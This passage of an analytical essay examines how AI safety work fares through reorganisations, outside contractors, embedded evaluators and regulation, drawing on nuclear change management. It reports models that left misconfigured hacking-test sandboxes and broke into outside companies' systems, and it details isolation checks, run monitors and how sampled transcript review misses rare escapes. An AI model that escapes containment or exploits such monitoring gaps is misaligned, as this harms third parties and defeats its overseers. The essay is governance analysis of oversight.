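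OpenAI could plausibly have lost safety skills even if its records are complete, because many experienced people have left. The same could happen at Google if its unhappy staff also leave. A list of departures can't establish whether skill has been lost; that would take a test of whether staff catch deliberately planted faults.

Both companies have implied something like the harmless removal of a redundant step. OpenAI called its changes streamlining, and Google said its new arrangement would make the teams' work more effective. Either may be right, but neither has published figures on what the teams caught before and after the change. The public record therefore doesn't show whether any procedure loosened after the July merger, the disputed changes to Preparedness or the move to global affairs.

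## What happens when AI safety work passes to another organisation?

Developers also hire outside firms to build and run some of their safety tests. This separates testers from the developer more than the moves inside OpenAI and Google did, because the two have separate managers and records and are connected only by a contract.

In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular is a Tel Aviv start-up that investors valued at $450 million in 2025 (ITPro, *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, 2026). Anthropic reported its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular regards all of these as a single issue and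 told the developers about it in late July. The Hugging Face attack was a separate failure.

Constantin argues that these incidents were largely a problem of managing one supplier, although they could easily look like four companies losing control of four models at once.

### Who was supposed to check the isolation?

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular supplied the test environments, and Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Neither company had properly checked for internet access before the tests began, or watched the logs closely enough to notice it. The earliest incident was in April, but neither company knew of the problem until Anthropic reviewed its records in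 late July.

Meta's account is shorter and blames its contractor. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said Meta learned of the incident from Irregular. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also traces Google's case to a misconfiguration by its testing partner. OpenAI likewise describes a misconfigured environment in tests run by Irregular. Irregular replied that no model had escaped from a sandbox and that there were "no current open issues".

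These statements show who set up the tests, but in the Meta and Google cases they don't show who should have checked the set-up or whether anyone was watching. Meta promised a full retrospective. It heard about the incident from its contractor, so its own staff had evidently not found it in any logs they could see.

Anthropic's case looks partly like a failed handover. Each company had an incomplete idea of what the other had done, much as the RAF assumed that the new safety centre would carry on its inspectorate's work. But a sound procedure would have caught the misunderstanding, and Anthropic admits that it didn't have one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It needed several, including a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed.

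Nobody has pointed to a broken rule that required such verification, so the incidents are poor evidence that a strict procedure loosened when it passed to a contractor. They better fit the explanation that a strict standard never reached the contractor. In early April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its own security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It says this work left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

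Anthropic's records allow a rough comparison between its own tests and its contractor's. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model entered outside systems. It later found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training and tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic says the wider search found no other case as serious, and that all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same contractor. Some of Anthropic's own sandboxes were also misconfigured, but none of those faults compromised outside systems.

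That pattern suggests the boundary between the companies mattered. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs were in the partner's environments, and hacking tests are unusually likely to make a model push against its limits. Anthropic also carried out the search itself.

It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, which is a poor way to find something so rare. If a reviewer reads a random 10% of transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six runs is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. With a 1% sample, it is about 6%. Checking the connection before the test would not have depended on luck, because the fault was there from the start.

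An outside tester can still monitor its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also had an incident that summer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, the institute itself detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test.

### What a contract has to settle

The contracts between Irregular and its customers are not public. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, advises companies that buy AI models to ask which outsiders test them, what network boundaries apply, and how the contracts divide responsibility and liability. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices. The practices show what Anthropic and the testing organisation have to agree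 on at each step, and where a gap could remain.

The first step is to put the isolation requirement in writing. Anthropic now specifies a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default and no outside connection except to the model. The model's instructions should also forbid it to use the internet, whereas the old ones stated only that it had no access. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

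Anthropic wants someone to verify before every evaluation that the environment meets the requirement. It also wants partners to have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses beforehand, under close human supervision, and to confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. But the guidance doesn't specify who should verify the configuration. If the contractor's engineers inspect the environment they have just built, there is no independent check, a problem the invented team's two-person rule avoided.

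During the test, the contractor should run a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond its task, the monitor should alert a human and end the test. Anthropic doesn't say whether that human works for the contractor or the developer. A contractor's employee can respond at once but may not know how the model usually behaves, while the developer's staff know the model but need live access to the contractor's systems.

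The authority to stop a single run therefore lies with the partner and its monitor. A developer can stop all of its own tests by withdrawing the model, but it cannot stop a contractor's work for other developers. Anthropic halted every hacking evaluation on 23 July, the day its review began. It had identified its three incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July. If any other customer was using the faulty environment in the meantime, Anthropic could not stop those tests and had not yet told Irregular of a reason to stop them.

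Anthropic has since resumed outside testing under the new practices and says it follows them internally too. The written procedure is now stricter than it was before the incidents. Only the partners' records, or Anthropic's, could show whether partners follow it day to day.

AI companies still have good reasons to use contractors. Anthropic says outside partners give it more varied tests than it could build alone, and an independent view of its models. But when four competitors use the same supplier, a mistake by that supplier can affect all of them.

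### Adding a check without giving one away

One way to tell an outside check from a handover is to ask what the developer would lose if the outsiders left. It would lose the tests that Irregular builds and runs if Irregular left, but only a second opinion if an embedded assessor did. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states more explicitly that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

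A developer's own checks can weaken if its staff begin to rely on an outside assessor. Suppose the staff catch 90% of faults and the assessor catches half of those they miss, so that together they catch 95%. If the staff relax and catch only 75%, the combined rate falls to 87.5%, which is lower than the staff's original rate alone. The developer would notice this only if it kept measuring how many faults its own staff found.

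### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with the four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. The newsletter thezvi quotes the announcement and several of the detailed terms, which differ a good deal between assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
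| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not stated | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

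Apollo formally has a fairly strong right to publish. OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. If an employee said that checks had been skipped, Apollo would therefore have to find records to prove it before publishing the claim, unless OpenAI confirmed the account.

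OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This would discourage people who want to report something without their managers knowing. OpenAI's October dismissals may already have discouraged them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

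METR may set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour and an analysis of internal incidents. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but haven't settled its scope.

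Goodfire's arrangement is the closest to ordinary consultancy. Goodfire will help debug training as well as assess it, which thezvi says "seems a lot like" contract work. The same newsletter cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it is still unusual for an independent reviewer to assess a company that has considered buying it.

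### Does this amount to employee-like access?

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators. The November agreements limit conversations with staff and give no access to internal messages, and many researchers think they fall well short of Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says he asked his colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

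OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to help establish best practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the voluntary Accord, signed in September, several developers agreed to independent assessment. The Accord may well require less than Altman promised.

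OpenAI is right that there is no industry standard, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But that doesn't settle whether OpenAI has kept a promise that Altman worded himself. METR had also published a proposal in October that assessors should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI could have used this proposal as a starting point, or explained which parts were unsafe or impractical.

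None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a more serious omission, at least for anyone who wants to know whether procedures have loosened, and thezvi calls checking this the primary function of an evaluator. Apollo could report that a model shows no sign of working against OpenAI, and METR could find every instance of misbehaviour in a training run, without either learning whether staff had inspected the sandbox before each test. Transluce's follow-on assessment may come closer, since it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

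Time also matters. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually spent six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Four months is much better than six days, but six people still won't be able to read everything.

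### How Anthropic's programme compares

Anthropic's agreement with METR provides access much closer to what Altman described. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing what was removed.

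Anthropic's terms for talking to staff differ even more from OpenAI's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. An employee who noticed a skipped check could mention it informally, though one who fears managers may still stay quiet. METR's remit also covers Anthropic's practices, so it could report on both whether staff follow procedures and how the models behave.

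METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

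Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. OpenAI's terms could change in the same way.

An evaluator's funding may also compromise its independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says that such work should eventually have pooled or government funding. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers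 they assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The resemblance is limited because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. METR can publish a damning report about Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides what to do about it and whether to invite METR back.

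### The US testing centre's new reporting line

A government body could avoid that weakness, as long as it was free to publish its findings. The United States created its AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In November 2024 the institute published its first model evaluation, together with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the two bodies found that an updated version of Claude gave answers its safeguards should have prevented. The testing depended on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

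The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had recently come informally under a White House office. Two former government officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report to that office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

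Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider tendency to treat model safety as a national security matter. He thinks this favours secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The president's staff could then receive a warning about a particular model that the public never sees.

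Others argue that a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Its budget is now $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Influence would be worth having if it led the government to act on a bad result, but the administration has so far preferred to let the industry regulate itself. The people who could give the centre's findings more weight also have a political reason to want those findings to be reassuring.

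The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. If the White House arrangement is as recent as the Associated Press reports, it probably didn't cause the halt. Unstable leadership is at least as plausible an explanation. The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. But nobody has publicly explained the halt, and the centre may still be testing models and sharing the results privately, in which case the tests could be as strict as ever.

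An informal reporting line is especially hard to assess because it may leave no order, date or published text to compare with later practice. The centre could remain an independent division on the organisation chart while its staff wait for an unofficial superior to approve each report. If the centre resumes publication, outsiders could check whether its reports include findings that embarrass a developer, as some in the 2024 report did, and ask who read each report before its release.

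## Which safeguards keep a procedure intact through a reorganisation?

Before managers at a British nuclear site put a safety team under a new boss, they must record the change, grade it by how much harm it could do and justify it in writing. Hazardous industries call this management of organisational change, which means formally reviewing a reorganisation's effect on safety before and after it happens. The White House, by contrast, reportedly put the American testing centre under a new boss informally.

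### Treating a reorganisation like a new valve

Engineers at a hazardous plant normally have to show that a new valve or pump is safe before they fit it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied the same principle to organisational changes in *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (INSAG-18, 2003), a short report for boards and senior executives.

In the same year, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a guide for chemical plants, oil platforms, railways and nuclear sites. In HSE's experience, companies often analyse organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to their plant. Its example is a 1992 fire at Castleford in Yorkshire that killed five employees of Hickson & Welch. They were cleaning a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganised, and the job was set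 up by inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager.

HSE's guide is advice, but nuclear operators have a legal duty under Licence Condition 36, which ONR's *LC 36* sets out in full. An operator must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, sort such changes by significance, and document why each is safe. ONR can order an operator to halt a change, which may then resume only with ONR's consent, but it expects to use that power rarely. The condition applies to head offices as well as sites, and ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors, extends the reviews to changes in the board. Operators should assume that any change could affect safety until they have shown otherwise.

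### Before the team moves

Nuclear operators keep a "baseline", a record of every post that could affect safety and the skills each requires. ONR tells inspectors to check that the operator has used the baseline to justify its current staffing, rather than assuming that staffing is adequate. Otherwise an operator could preserve a team that was already too small.

HSE explains how to compare the old organisation with the new one. The company lists everyone whom the change will affect, with their tasks, skills and working hours, including paperwork and emergency duties. It then looks for tasks that nobody will have after the change and for people who will have too many. The staff themselves need to take part, because some of what they do isn't written down anywhere. For the invented team, the result might look like this:

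| What the isolation check needs | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a test | The head of the team always backs the checker | The new head of division confirms the checker's authority in writing |
| Time | About 267 hours a year | The same hours, in named people's schedules |
| News of network changes | Engineers tell the checker as a courtesy | Engineers must report each change before the next test |
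| Knowledge of weak spots | Two experienced checkers remember them | The two write notes and train their successors |
| A route for repeated faults | The checker tells the executive who approves servers | The checker still reports to that executive directly |

A manager working from job descriptions would probably miss the third and fourth rows.

The company then grades the move. ONR suggests four categories, based on how far safety could fall if the company planned or carried out the change badly. The grade ignores any precautions the company intends to take. Category 1 includes selling a site or outsourcing a safety function on a large scale, and needs ONR's agreement. Category 2 includes a large cut to a safety team. The company must give at least 20 working days' notice of such a change, so that ONR can decide whether to review it. Category 3 covers changes with minor effects, and Category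 4 covers those with negligible effects. For both, the company only needs to keep a register for inspectors to sample.

The invented team's move is hard to categorise because ONR's examples put changes involving more than one division in Category 1 but transfers of responsibility between departments in Category 3. ONR wants operators to use the higher grade when in doubt, and an escaped model could harm other organisations, so a careful company would choose Category 1 or 2.

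Companies can avoid a high grade by dividing a large change into several small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". If OpenAI's July merger and the reported break-up of its Preparedness team were part of one plan, ONR's approach would have required OpenAI to assess them together.

Someone independent then has to challenge the plan. HSE notes that managers find it hard to be objective about a change because they may be enthusiastic, short of money, under pressure from a parent company or exhausted. ONR adds that people who run these reviews need specific training, and that seniority alone doesn't make them competent. For the isolation check, the reviewer could be an experienced tester from a third division, who would watch a check and ask the checker what she looks for that isn't documented.

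### During the move and a year later

Large moves should happen in stages, with a hold point after each stage where work on the move stops until somebody confirms that the necessary preparations are complete. The invented company might train the new checkers and have them work alongside the old ones before handing over the job. HSE warns that a transition usually increases the workload, even if its purpose is to cut staff, because people have to train and write new procedures while doing their normal jobs. It therefore advises against cutting staff before the preparations are complete.

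Both regulators prefer early signs of trouble, such as overtime or a maintenance backlog, to accident rates. HSE also advises companies to start measuring before the change, so that they have something to compare the later figures with. Suppose that before the move, a second person checked 97% of the invented team's tests before they started, and the checkers caught 90% of deliberately planted faults. The company could agree to halt the move if any of these things happened:

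- four or more tests in a month start without a second check;
- the new checkers find fewer than 16 of 20 planted faults;
- a manager overrules a checker without giving a written reason;
- a checker learns of a network change only after a test has run.

A limit that is too strict will halt good moves, so the first two limits need some arithmetic. The team runs about 33 tests a month. If it still checks 97% of them, it will reach the first limit by chance in about 1.7% of months, or once in five years. If it checks only 80%, it has a 92% chance of reaching the limit in the first month. On the second limit, checkers who really catch 90% of faults will pass about 96% of the time, and those who catch only 70% will pass about 24%.

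A halt gives the company time to find and fix the cause. If the team reaches a limit again a month later, the company should reverse the move. ONR suggests that operators stay able to reverse a change for a suitable period when the possible consequences are serious. The old division would have to keep its posts, tools and network access for perhaps six months. This is expensive, but a company that has already laid off its old checkers can't reverse the move.

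HSE recommends another review six months to a year later, because some effects are slow to appear. For example, in September 1999, workers at JCO's uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium solution straight into a tank, bypassing equipment meant to prevent a nuclear chain reaction. Three of them developed radiation sickness. JCO had restructured a year earlier. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) recounts that the restructuring had given the crew more work and night shifts, and that the crew then lost its most experienced member to ill health. A review in the first month could easily have come too early to detect that loss.

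### Do the reviews work?

Much of the case for these reviews rests on accidents that followed badly managed reorganisations. Tait and Whitehead, safety engineers at Atkins, describe six, including Tokaimura, Hatfield and the Nimrod crash. Another is the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two people and cut off natural gas supplies for two weeks. Esso had moved experienced engineers away from the site to save money and redefined the supervisors' jobs, without adequately assessing the risk of either change. A review beforehand would have given someone the chance to ask who would help the operators if something unusual happened at the plant.

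Tait and Whitehead conclude that all six accidents followed failures in managing organisational change. But they picked these accidents to illustrate the danger, so the pattern is weak evidence of how often unreviewed reorganisations lead to harm. They also use the term "reorganisation" loosely. At Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988, the main change they describe is a system of temporary promotions to cover for absent staff. The six cases don't show how many accidents a review would have prevented, either. ONR's green rating for its inspection of the Dounreay merger shows that a site can carry out the process well, which is easier to establish than whether the process prevented any harm.

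In Britain, according to Tait and Whitehead, only the nuclear industry has strict rules specifically for organisational change. Chemical sites and oil platforms must revise their safety documents after a significant reorganisation, but the law doesn't specify how to manage the reorganisation itself. Researchers could compare training gaps and overtime after similar reorganisations in different industries, although nuclear sites differ from chemical plants in many other ways. A comparison within the nuclear industry might be fairer. Operators already keep registers of their changes, so researchers could check whether moves with hold points caused fewer problems than similar moves without them.

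A common objection is that the reviews turn into paperwork. Tait and Whitehead themselves warn that managers under financial pressure may see them as an obstacle and reduce them to "box-ticking exercises". The invented team's new manager could copy the risk assessment from an earlier move, and a hurried reviewer might check only that he had filled in every section. ONR's inspectors try to prevent this by interviewing staff and verifying a sample of the promised actions. But the Nimrod team passed two audits before the crash, so outside inspection may still miss a superficial review.

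The reviews can also delay a reorganisation that would make people safer. After the attack on Hugging Face, it might have been more dangerous for OpenAI to wait twenty working days before putting containment specialists in charge of its test environments than to move them hastily. ONR's guidance does allow temporary changes, provided operators set an end date and decide how to undo the change or make it permanent. ONR also accepts that a new organisation's structure may not be "right first time" and should be able to evolve. This flexibility would suit young AI companies, as long as they did not keep renewing their temporary changes.

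Someone has to notice a change before anyone can review it. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* notes that even an organisation that seems static changes, for example as its workforce ages. Norm drift is even harder to catch through review, because nobody proposes it.

### Repairing structure and repairing norms

Barkett and colleagues recommend structural and cultural remedies based on four mechanisms they identified in earlier disasters. Under the structural remedies, safety staff would report through managers who are insulated from release deadlines, and could halt a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. Developers would also record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to somebody outside the production chain.

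Nuclear operators have a similar safeguard. A guideline from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) describes an "elevation", a formal letter in which independent overseers tell a line manager that there has been too little progress on a known problem and ask for a plan.

A duty to reply would have helped Leon Ray, the NASA engineer whose memos about the shuttle's booster joints apparently got no answer. It would have done less to restrain Lawrence Mulloy, because he had an explanation for waiving the launch constraint. If NASA had published its reasons for each waiver, outsiders could at least have seen that it was waiving the same constraint flight after flight. AI developers could likewise publish their reasons for overruling safety staff, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

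Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone would be enough, because norms can drift while everyone follows the rules. They therefore want developers to teach staff about the normalisation of deviance and to investigate odd model behaviour instead of classing it as a familiar risk. Before each release, staff should imagine that it has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. Each new generation of models should need its own evidence of safety, however well the last one behaved. During a staged release, the company should stop at each stage unless it has evidence that moving to the next is safe.

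Reviewing exceptions is a more routine way to catch drift. The invented company could make every exception to the isolation rule expire after a month, and send the third request for the same exception to somebody outside the team. Under that rule, somebody other than Mulloy would have decided on the O-ring waivers after the second one. But the review depends on people asking for exceptions. Testers who reuse yesterday's set-up because it has already passed a check may not think they need one, so somebody would also have to compare a sample of test logs with the rule. ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors* is broader and lists nine warning flags for inspectors to record, including complacency, deviation from standards and poorly managed change.

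*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can't predict the effect of borrowing any of these cultural measures from elsewhere. In the paper's account, safety culture develops from an organisation's history, its incentives and who holds power in it, so it can't be installed like an operating system.

Kroll and colleagues point out, for example, that being allowed to raise a concern is different from preventing an accident. The invented team's checker may have permission to object, but if her manager reopens the argument at every deadline, she will often lose. Her objection will reliably stop a test only if the company has decided beforehand that it should and has accepted the consequences. Appointing an official critic has similar limits. In experiments, a person told to play devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues could tell the disagreement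 wasn't genuine. Kroll and colleagues add that a critic without independence, information, protection or influence may create only the appearance of scrutiny.

A training course is a weak remedy on its own. A checker may learn all about the Challenger disaster and then return to a manager who wants the test finished by noon. Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training improves safety considerably, when it helps people speak across ranks and share an understanding of the system. Protection for dissent also depends on what staff have seen happen to others. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, a new promise of protection might reassure few people, whatever the real reason for them.

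A company moving a safety team should therefore settle authority, time and information first. It can write these down and verify them within weeks, and training will achieve little without them. But they won't necessarily change existing habits, so the company should keep reviewing exceptions and test logs for at least a year.

### What AI law requires

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. As enacted in 2025, the law also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

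Suppose the invented team's new manager weakens the isolation rule. If the rule is part of the company's framework and the change is material, the company must publish the change within a month. If he leaves the wording alone but stops waiting for the checker, the company has nothing to publish. It may still be breaking its duty to comply with its own framework, but only if the framework contains the rule, and frameworks are rarely that detailed. SB 53 can therefore apply when a reorganisation leads a company to break a published promise, but it doesn't regulate the reorganisation itself.

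Singer and colleagues say that one of the choices California faces in implementing SB 53 is how much detail frameworks should contain. Requiring frameworks to name teams and managers would make more reorganisations visible, but frequent small amendments could make the important ones harder to notice. Singer and colleagues also say that SB 53 has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois, so New York's RAISE Act may well leave the same gap.

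The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to covering a reorganisation. Developers that sign it commit to defining who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at each level of the company, and to giving those people appropriate resources. A developer that closed a team and didn't reassign its work could therefore break the code even if its framework stayed the same. But signing is voluntary, and the commitment covers the resulting structure, so a signatory doesn't have to assess a reorganisation before carrying it out. None of the three gives a regulator ONR's power to halt a reorganisation.

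A developer could close much of this gap by promising in its framework to review any move that affects a team doing the work the framework describes, and to publish who was responsible for that work before and after the move. In California, SB 53 would then require the developer to keep that promise.
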